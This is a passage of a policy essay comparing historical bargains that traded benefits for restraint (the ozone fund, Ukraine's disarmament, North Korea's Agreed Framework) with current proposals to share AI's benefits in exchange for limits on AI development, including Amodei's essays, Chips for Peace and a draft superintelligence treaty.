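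The restraint has largely held, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a major CFC had been rising since about 2012. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, where some foam manufacturers were apparently still using the chemical illegally. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government stepped up inspections.

### Reactor fuel for Ukraine's warheads

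When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the issue, describes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) how the United States and Russia persuaded Ukraine to give them up.

Ukraine's arsenal was not fully usable. Its troops guarded the warheads, but the Russians had removed the firing devices from those in storage. American officials understood that launching a missile took orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents, though they thought Ukraine might be able to get round this. But the weapons were ageing, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing.

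Ukraine's government wanted compensation because the highly enriched uranium in a warhead is valuable. Engineers can dilute it with other uranium to make fuel for power stations, and the country depended on nuclear power. An agreement with Russia in September 1993 collapsed almost at once. Trust was low on the American side too. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reports that US officials conceded the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, had twice agreed to similar measures and then reneged.

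The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), which Kravchuk signed with Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, dealt with this by having both sides deliver at the same time. Within ten months, Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, which the Russians would take apart while Ukrainian representatives watched. Russia was short of money to make the fuel, so the United States advanced Russia $60 million for uranium it had already agreed to buy. Ukraine would also receive at least $175 million in American aid to dismantle missiles, bombers and silos.

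In February 1994 Russian and Ukrainian officials worked out monthly schedules for delivering the warheads and the fuel. The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March. Ukrainian officials complained that the Russians were slow to start, but the fuel began to arrive in April. If Russia had taken that first shipment and sent nothing, Ukraine would have lost about 3 per cent of its strategic warheads and could have kept the rest.

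The presidents put two promises that were too awkward to publish in private letters. Kravchuk promised to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996, sooner than his parliament expected. Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the shorter-range warheads that Ukraine had given Russia in 1992, and Russia paid by writing off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine had received nothing for those weapons when it gave them up, and it could claim payment two years later mainly because it still held the long-range ones. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt threatened to stop the final transfers, but the two governments settled it, and the last trains left Ukraine on 31 May.

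The security assurances worked differently. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but none of them promised to defend it.

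Ukraine proposed a treaty, but Pifer explains that American officials refused and kept the assurances from being legally binding because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. They also insisted on the word "assurance" rather than "guarantee". Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the negotiators recorded that the weaker English meaning applied. The public later forgot this distinction. Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum*, for example, introduces the document as one under which the three powers "were to guarantee" Ukraine's sovereignty.

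For twenty years Ukraine did not use the memorandum's provision for consultations. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* finds it curious that Kyiv did not invoke it during a territorial dispute with Russia in 2003, or when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. When Ukraine asked for consultations that March, the Russian foreign minister stayed away. He later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the text plainly contains more than that. Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

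Russia delivered the fuel while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold, and broke the assurances after they were gone. Ukraine might have done better to ask for more goods and fewer assurances. But nobody was offering a defence treaty, and Pifer argues that keeping the weapons would have cost more than Ukraine could afford and cut it off from the West. Few people in 1994 expected a major war with Russia. Ukraine's leaders probably valued good relations with the United States and Europe more than either the fuel or the memorandum.

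### Oil and reactors for North Korea's freeze

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), which it signed with the United States that October, it would freeze all three and its reprocessing plant in exchange for oil at once and two light-water reactors later. These also make plutonium, but in normal use it is less suitable for bombs. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the light-water reactors, mostly with South Korean money.

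| Promise | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant | Within a month | The freeze held from November 1994 to December 2002. |
| Heavy fuel oil | 150,000 tons in the first year, later 500,000 tons a year | Deliveries were sometimes late. KEDO stopped them from December 2002. |
| Two reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each | Target date of 2003 | KEDO suspended work in December 2003 and cancelled the project in May 2006. |
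| Both sides lower barriers to trade | Within three months | The United States eased a few restrictions in 1995 and many more in 2000. |
| Full inspection of North Korea's nuclear past | Before it receives key reactor parts | The project never reached this stage. |
| North Korea dismantles the frozen plants | When the new reactors are complete | The project never reached this stage. |

*Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, a Congressional Research Service report (Manyin and Nikitin 2014), puts United States payments to KEDO between 1995 and 2003 at $403.7 million. The reactors required far more money. KEDO's *LWR Turnkey Contract* gives the value of the main contract as $4.18 billion and shows that it took effect only in February 2000, more than five years after the agreement. Figures in *KEDO funding*, a chart compiled from the organisation's 2005 annual report, suggest that it had raised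 only about $54 million for the reactors by the end of 1999. Joel Wit (1999), an American diplomat who had worked on the agreement, wrote that year about funding shortfalls and political obstacles in the United States and the region. KEDO raised more than $1 billion for the reactors from 2000 to 2002.

The freeze was valuable. History News Network cites an American intelligence estimate that without it, North Korea could by then have been producing enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year. The estimate assumes North Korea would have finished the larger reactors, which is uncertain. But the restraint was easy to reverse because about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium stayed in storage inside North Korea, whereas Ukraine's warheads had gone to Russia for dismantling.

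### Who broke the deal

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. American officials said the North Koreans admitted it, which North Korea later denied. In November KEDO voted to stop the oil shipments. According to KEDO's own history, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that by April North Korea claimed to have almost finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

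The *Agreed Framework* does not mention enrichment, but it commits North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment plants. Nautilus Institute's *The Agreed Framework Is Dead, Long Live the Agreed Framework* therefore finds "no innocent explanation" for North Korea's enrichment programme, though it adds that political appointees under George W. Bush already opposed the agreement and now had a perfect opportunity to end it. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that intelligence about enrichment had been building since 1998. American officials had said that secret nuclear work would end American obligations.

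The journalist Selig Harrison asks in *Did North Korea Cheat* whether Washington exaggerated the threat by blurring the difference between enriching uranium for weapons and enriching it to lower levels. Both broke the agreement, but only enrichment for weapons would have been an urgent threat. Later evidence supports part of the American case. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that the engineer A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a large enrichment plant. Neither fact establishes how advanced the country's enrichment programme was by 2002. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, North Korea then had no nuclear weapons, probably no highly enriched uranium and only a beginner's centrifuge programme.

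North Korea also had complaints, because the reactors were years behind and the United States had been slow to lift sanctions. According to History News Network, Washington got what it most wanted at the start and did not keep its side of the bargain. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *A Nuclear Dilemma* argued instead that North Korea had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and should lose its claim to the reactors.

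Most likely, North Korea was the first to break its word on a matter of substance, and the United States then responded in a way that made its own position worse. The enrichment programme was years from producing a bomb, while the rods at Yongbyon were months from yielding plutonium. In *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, roughly estimates that North Korea had no bombs in 2000, material for four to six in 2008, and material for about 45 in 2020.

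It is less clear that finishing the reactors would have kept North Korea from the bomb. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), a memoir by someone who worked on the project, says there is no way of knowing. North Korea's grid needed an expensive upgrade before it could use the electricity, the reactors' suppliers wanted protection against liability, and the US Senate still had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement. But the memoir argues that Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, valued the reactors, which he could see under construction from the coastal railway, mainly as tangible evidence that the United States meant to change the relationship.

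Later offers secured less restraint from North Korea. Manyin and Nikitin recount that it froze and partly disabled Yongbyon from 2007 in return for more oil, then left the talks in 2009 and tested a second bomb. In February 2012 it agreed to stop testing, and the United States offered 240,000 tons of food aid, but the arrangement collapsed after North Korea launched a satellite in April. By then it had bombs to give up, and the rewards were smaller than the two power stations it had been offered earlier.

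### Predictions against outcomes

| View | Ozone fund | Ukraine | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not trade security for wealth | No prediction, since no weapon was at stake | Ukraine keeps its warheads unless it gets real protection. Wrong: it settled for assurances. | North Korea takes the reward and keeps a route to the bomb. Right about enrichment, but the plutonium freeze held for eight years. |
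| The reward carries the danger with it | Little danger. Mostly right, though HCFCs later needed their own phase-out. | Little danger, because reactor fuel is too weak for a bomb. Right. | The oil is harmless but the reactors are not. Untested, because KEDO never finished them. |
| The bargain works with non-rivals | Poorer countries accept a moderate payment. Right. | A deal between quarrelling neighbours fails. Wrong about the warheads. | A deal with an enemy fails. Right in the end. |
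| The wealth is too distant | Early money works. Right. | Prompt fuel works. Right. | Oil sustains the freeze and distant reactors add little. Uncertain, because Kim may have valued the reactors as a sign of commitment. |
| The promise is not credible | Recipients accept because they can stop if the money stops. Right. | Ukraine accepts the matched exchange but gives nothing for bare assurances. Right about the exchange, doubtful about the assurances. | Each side holds something back. Right, but it does not predict who will cheat first. |

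Ukraine is the hardest case for the view that rivals do not trade security for wealth. A defender could reply that Ukraine gave up little security, since it could not easily use or maintain the weapons, and that it was seeking another kind of protection by moving closer to the West. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because no outcome could count against the view if every state that accepts a bargain is assumed to have had no real need for the weapon.

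The explanations based on delay and credibility fit the three cases best, partly because they are hard to tell apart. A promise that takes nine years to fulfil gives the promisor nine years to change its mind. North Korea, for example, signed its agreement with the Clinton administration but had to rely on the Bush administration to deliver what was promised.

### What three cases cannot separate

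Suppose success depends only on whether the parties are rivals, whether the reward is prompt and whether the promise is credible, with each answered yes or no. That gives eight possible combinations, of which these cases cover three. Each of the other five could succeed or fail, so 32 (2⁵) different rules would fit the evidence, including the rule that only a prompt reward matters and the rule that only credibility does.

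The cases also differ in more than three ways. The ozone fund coincided with trade penalties and cheap substitutes, Ukraine faced pressure from two great powers, and North Korea had a hostile army across its border. These circumstances may have mattered more than the reward, as may also be true of restraint under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The outcomes are open to argument too, because North Korea's eight-year freeze was a failure if the aim was to disarm the country but a success if the aim was to gain time.

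Selection is a problem here, as in the studies of nuclear aid. Governments may design careful exchanges, with schedules and monitors, mainly where they already expect the other side to accept.

More cases would help, especially one in which a determined rival received a prompt and well-secured offer, which none of these three provides. Better records would also help. Much of the American record on North Korea remains classified, according to the National Security Archive, and North Korea's own archives are closed. The most useful document would be North Korea's order to seek centrifuges. If the government gave the order before or soon after signing the agreement, it probably never meant to rely on the reactors. If it gave the order in 1998 or later and cited the delays, that would considerably strengthen the views about distance and credibility.

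A government that plans to cheat and one that is insuring itself against a broken promise might buy the same equipment in the same year, so the date alone would not be conclusive. To tell them apart, historians would need to know what Kim's advisers planned to do when the reactors neared completion and the inspectors asked to see everything. Budgets for upgrading the electricity grid would be a good clue, since a government that expected to use two large reactors would have had to start planning how to connect them.

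## Proposals to trade AI's benefits for restraint

Proposals to trade AI's benefits for restraint are much vaguer than the promise made to North Korea, which was for two reactors of a stated size by a target date. Most name the party that should hold back, but few give a date for the reward, and hardly any explain what would stop the party making the promise from keeping everything. Governments have begun to share AI with other countries, mainly to win customers and allies.

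### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most general case in a 2018 talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto", as in a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argued that advanced AI could multiply the world's resources so many times that nearly every group could have most of what it wanted, and that people who understood this in advance would have less reason to fight over their shares.

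The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that two powers each hold half the world's resources, and that every doubling of a power's resources adds the same amount to its satisfaction. The two can share the coming growth equally, or one can fight for all of it. For simplicity, assume that the loser of a fight keeps what it has today and that fighting uses up no resources. The numbers below are invented, and the gains in satisfaction are expressed as natural logarithms.

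| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal share of the growth | Gain from taking all the growth | Chance of winning at which a fight becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.69 | 58 per cent |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.94 | 78 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.60 | 91 per cent |

The chance of winning that a power needs to justify fighting rises from somewhat better than even with modest growth to near certainty with thousandfold growth.

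Abundance also means that a giver loses little by sharing. If one power captured the whole thousandfold expansion and gave the other 1 per cent of it, the giver would lose about 0.01 on this scale. The recipient would have about twenty-one times as much as before, a gain of 3.0. A leader would therefore gain little by breaking such a promise, which answers part of the commitment problem.

But in the same example the recipient starts as the giver's equal and ends up with about 1 per cent of the giver's resources. It would be far richer than before but unable to defend itself. A government that cares mainly about security would refuse however large the world's total became, as Stalin probably would have. Drexler's later essays discuss how AI might help rivals verify each other's conduct and build forces suited only to defence, which suggests that he does not think wealth is enough either.

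Unlike most later offers, Drexler's is meant for the chief rivals. It is also the least like a contract, because he described a goal that rivals could share without specifying who would pay whom, in what form, or under what guarantee.

### Amodei in 2024 and in 2026

The plainest offer to share AI's benefits in exchange for restraint is in a short passage on peace and government in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, poor countries and mental health.

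Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He called this offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. Eventually the coalition's worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same terms and "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

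The offer therefore has two kinds of recipient. Weaker states would come first, and would give political support in return. The chief rival, plainly China, would give up the race itself, but only after it had fallen behind and lost its allies. Amodei did not say whether "benefits" meant money, medicines, access to models or something else, and he described nothing that would oblige the coalition to keep providing them once its rivals had stopped competing. This missing obligation is the plan's weakest point, because the plan depends on first removing the rival's means of objecting.

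Amodei's more recent writing seems to have dropped the offer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) again describes AI as a source of cures and faster growth, but presents these benefits as a reason to keep building it, not as something to offer China. The September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In describing the third step, Amodei mentions the difficulty of verifying compliance but no reward for it.

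*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination with China in Amodei's essay, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level would limit how fast AI systems may improve their own successors. Amodei models it on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missile numbers in the 1970s. In such a bargain, each side's reward is the other's restraint, and neither hands over any wealth. According to the article, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

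The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also backed restrictions on sending chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He repeated the combination in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarizes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This summary keeps the stick of 2024 but does not mention the carrot of sharing AI's benefits.

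The change had begun to show by the summer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies.

The change has a reasonable explanation. In 2024 Amodei described how a long contest might end, while in 2026 he wanted to slow development within months because he feared that AI systems could soon escape control. Governments that share that fear have a reason to hold back even without being offered a share of AI's benefits, though others might still want one.

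Both versions also depend on a lead of unknown size. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the September essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should keep that lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Unless the leader can say when it will feel safe, a rival has no way to know when its reward would begin, and Baruch's stages left Moscow with a similar doubt in 1946.

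### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, published *Chips for Peace* in Lawfare in July 2024. His title refers to Eisenhower's programme, and he proposed that the United States and its allies form a group whose members make three commitments:

1. They regulate the most advanced AI at home to reduce dangers to the public and to other countries.
2. They share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.
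3. They act together to stop countries outside the group from undermining the first two commitments.

The third commitment pressures countries to join. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes the group as an alliance committed to safe development and to keeping high-risk models from non-members. Members receive benefits and must follow the rules, while countries that stay out may find it hard to buy what they need to build their own AI.

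The recipients are mostly weaker states, but the leading states would accept some restraint too, since American companies would also be regulated. The plan resembles the seabed convention in this way, because states able to mine had to both share the benefits and accept limits. The United States refused those terms for an industry that did not yet exist. With AI it would give up much more, though it would also write the rules itself.

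O'Keefe and several colleagues had earlier suggested a way to bind the promisor. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), they proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which would now be over $1 trillion a year. A company loses little by signing while such profits are improbable, and a court could later enforce the contract. But recipients don't have to do anything in return for the money, so the clause on its own is a form of charity. A government could make it a bargain by tying a country's share to restraint, although the company's home state would then have to let the money leave.

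### What there is to share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues set out what a promisor could share and why it might want to, without advocating any one scheme. The options cover the resources that go into AI, the finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

Resources include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. They give the recipient the most independence, but therefore also help it compete the most. Access to finished systems can come through an app, a connection that lets a customer's software use a model on the supplier's computers, or a model that anyone may download. The supplier can cut off the first two within minutes but can never recall a downloaded model, just as Canada could not recall what Indian engineers had learned from CIRUS. Money could come from company profits or taxes, or the recipient could be given equity, which would make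 it a part-owner.

A promisor that wants to keep its leverage should therefore rent out access, and a recipient that doubts the promisor should ask for hardware or a downloadable model. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around promised benefits and then loses them could be worse off than if it had never been promised anything. They also mention conditions that would deepen its dependence, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use the supplier's cloud services. They think commitment and accountability mechanisms will probably be necessary.

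An offer of ordinary access to chatbots would give most countries little reason to accept restraint, because they already have it. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in all but a few countries, which included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Access would therefore be a new benefit mainly for the states that American suppliers deliberately exclude, and China has good models of its own. An offer to anyone else would have to include something scarcer, such as large amounts of computing power.

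The paper suggests that a rival that is behind might invest less in AI if it could count on a portion of the leader's windfall and some useful technology, because losing the race would then hurt it less. But it warns that the wrong kind of sharing could encourage the rival to race by helping it catch up. If the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer competitors a restricted and conditional share to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. As with Amodei's 2024 plan, rivals would have to rely on the leader's goodwill when they had the least to bargain with.

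Some sharing needs no bargain. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit because a collision there endangers everyone's satellites. Dennis and colleagues suggest that defensive cyber tools and systems for detecting disease outbreaks could be shared in the same way. They advise those who want to help poorer countries to fund digital infrastructure and useful applications now, while governments discuss the more ambitious exchanges in a dedicated forum.

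### The draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) reverses the emphasis, proposing strict restraint and only a small reward. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably destroy humanity if companies built it with current methods. The proposed halt could last for decades.

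The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council. The agreement's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations).

| What a developer wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Train with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Officials must approve and monitor it |
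| Train with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keep more chips than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a monitored facility |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers build stronger models with less computation. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to chips.

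Under the plan proposed by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would each receive the other's restraint and a way to verify it. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused without the rest of the world, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers accept that their plan gives up America's technological lead. China would therefore benefit greatly from the end of a race in which it is behind, but it would not receive a share of anyone's wealth.

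The proposal offers other states more familiar terms. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join once they understand the danger. Benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage the others, and those that still refuse could face economic sanctions. The inspections are designed to detect secret training of large models and would not show whether a small country had received the computing power it was promised.

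Restraint also shrinks the reward in this plan. If nobody may train a more capable model, members can share only the benefits of present systems, without the larger profits or better medicines that such a model might have produced. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this sacrifice and think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it. A government that puts the danger much lower would give up a great deal under the agreement and get very little in return. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

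### A Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, led by the activist Rufo Guerreschi, takes its name and much of its ambition from the 1946 plan. It wants governments to create a powerful international body for AI by treaty, and it has tried to persuade people close to President Trump that he should propose the treaty jointly with China. The campaign borrows its method from the American constitutional convention of 1787. A group of states would call an assembly with a mandate to draft a charter, so that no single state could block the result.

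The new body could ban dangerous AI everywhere. It would also run a joint public-private laboratory, whose capabilities and profits would belong to the member states. The chief rivals and the weaker states would therefore share ownership on the same terms.

Ownership is a better guarantee than a promise of payment. A part-owner has votes, can see the accounts, and does not have to wait for a foreign parliament to approve a transfer every year. But the laboratory's data centres would have to be in some country's territory, and that country's government could seize them, a risk Oppenheimer's group recognised for its atomic plants. Chinese officials might also share the old Soviet suspicion that Americans would be in control, especially if most of the laboratory's staff came from American companies.

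No major power has adopted the plan. A leading country would give up the most, since it would trade its own companies' advantage for one share among many.

### What governments are doing

The largest American effort is a sales programme, begun in July 2025 when Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, which combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims were to spread American technology and standards and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers must obey American export rules, but the order includes no request that they refrain from developing their own AI. The Biden administration's programme was smaller and closer to aid. Dennis and colleagues cite its 2024 pledge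 of $100 million to expand training and access in developing countries, and they expected it too might win support for American policies.

Offers of access to AI chips have come closer to trading benefits for restraint. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let close allies buy advanced chips freely, kept the ban on sales to China, and set quotas for most other countries. A government with a quota could roughly double it, to about 100,000 chips, by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

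The United States preferred separate deals. The same month, it announced a plan for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates promised to prevent American technology from reaching others. A year earlier G42, the Emirates' main AI company, had agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal that brought it a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. As in the nuclear agreement of 2009, the Emirates accepted real conditions in return for advanced technology. This time the conditions restrict whom it deals with, so it may build the most powerful AI it can as long as China does not benefit.

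In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He did not ask China to limit its AI research in return.

China's offers go mainly to developing countries. Dennis and colleagues note that its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists "shared benefits" as one of three basic principles, and includes help with infrastructure and access to products. China followed it with a plan for training and technical cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese firms also release many of their strongest models for anyone to download. Recipients do not have to give up an AI programme to get any of this. The offers bring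 China customers and goodwill, and perhaps votes when governments decide on international rules.

The United Nations asks for no restraint either, and it has the least to give. In 2024 its members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest could also be used to discuss benefit-sharing. In February 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to build basic AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. The recipients are not close to building advanced AI, so they would have little to give up in any case.

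In September 2026, after Trump had received Xi Jinping, the White House announced a line for reporting AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments had met about AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 announcements offered neither side a share of the other's gains and set no limit on what either may build. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), leaves little room for such a limit.

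Even people who want a much more ambitious dialogue don't propose sharing wealth. The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would have senior officials meet every three months in a neutral country to discuss dangers that neither country can escape alone, such as engineered diseases, accidental nuclear escalation and uncontrolled AI systems. Its author published it in the China newsletter Sinocism and says he wrote it with the help of an AI model. The proposal says that neither side should have to compromise its legitimate security, economic or technological interests, which would rule out most of what restraint has meant since 1946.

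### The proposals compared

Only three of the proposals (Drexler's, Amodei's from 2024 and the Baruch campaign's) offer the chief rival a share of AI's benefits, and Amodei's would reach the rival last. Dennis and colleagues suggest that such an offer could be made during a period of American dominance. A blank cell in the table means the author does not specify that part of the proposal.

| Proposal | Who promises | Who must hold back | What is shared | When it is delivered | What binds the promisor |
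|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2018 | | Rival powers, all of them | Greatly expanded resources | | |
| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Chief rivals, who stop competing; other states give political support | "Benefits" of powerful AI | To friendly states first and to rivals once they give up | |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | The United States and its allies | Member states, which regulate advanced AI and keep it from non-members | Benefits of safe systems | | An agreement among the members |
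| Dennis and colleagues, 2025 | Leading AI states and companies | Mostly weaker states; rivals only under restrictions | Computing power and other resources, access to models, or money | Low-risk help now, the rest after negotiation | Commitment and accountability mechanisms, still to be designed |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The United States and China | All states, including those two | Security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | | An international agreement, with inspection of chips |
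| Baruch Plan for AI | Member states, ideally led by the United States and China | All states | Ownership of a joint laboratory, its capabilities and its profits | | A treaty and shared ownership |

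## Whether the historical record applies to AI

Several of these proposals take their names or methods from nuclear history, so their value depends partly on whether that history is a good guide to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the two technologies differ in many ways but finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which methods would fail.

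Earlier offers succeeded or failed for particular reasons, such as fear of a rival or a promised reward that never arrived. AI could differ from atomic energy in many ways without changing those reasons, so only the differences that affect the bargain matter here.

### The case that it does

In 1946 the Soviet Union faced a rival whose nuclear technology could produce both electricity and bombs. AI likewise promises wealth and military strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the American government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million. Even a commercial lead can look military from abroad. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made a famous Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A government that sees its rival's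 companies this way will not regard a share of their profits as adequate compensation for being weaker.

The country leading in AI may also have no need to pay later. Patell and Guest study a more basic promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They think others might doubt this promise because a country with overwhelming power would care less about its reputation or foreign retaliation, and because its leaders might change, or change their minds, once domination became possible. Both reasons also apply to a promise to share wealth. Keeping that promise might cost a very rich country almost nothing, as Drexler argued, but the other country would have to survive to receive its share.

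Finally, the leader's help could strengthen a competitor, as the CIRUS reactor strengthened India's weapons programme. Patell and Guest point out that an AI system with no obviously threatening abilities could still speed up research, which could lead to weapons.

### The case that it does not

No nuclear power station existed when Baruch spoke in 1946, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, but AI is already a business. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, and revenue has grown a good deal since. A government can try AI before deciding what a share is worth, which governments could not do with the technologies they were offered shares in in 1946 and 1982.

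The gains may also be far larger, because AI has uses in nearly every kind of work, but estimates vary widely. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add more than 2 per cent to American output by 2034, and a McKinsey forecast of a 5 to 13 per cent boost by 2040. No great power would give up a decisive weapon for a share of 13 per cent. The argument works only if growth is closer to the scale Drexler imagined. But a technology capable of that would probably transform armies too, which would make restraint more dangerous.

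AI differs more clearly in delivery. North Korea waited years for reactors that never came, whereas a supplier can provide access to an AI model the day an agreement is made and continue for as long as the recipient keeps its word. The supplier can also withdraw access quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its services, wherever they operated.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three other reasons for rejecting the comparison. AI is useful throughout the economy, and no input to it is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its strategic value also rises gradually as it improves, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA. But the difficulty of withholding AI also weakens any offer to share it, because there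 is little reason to accept restraint in return for a model if a similar one is free to download.

### Separating safe uses from dangerous ones

Trading peaceful technology for restraint is safest when the technology shared does not also help with dangerous uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that peaceful and dangerous uses can be separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without being able to make bomb material, but an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

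They overstate the contrast by treating plutonium reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, although some countries do it to make reactor fuel. The line between peaceful and military nuclear work was partly negotiated, and governments first drew it in the wrong place when they classed the CIRUS reactor as peaceful. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and Hatz and her co-author note that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. They suggest "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests detect a dangerous ability that the parties specified in advance.

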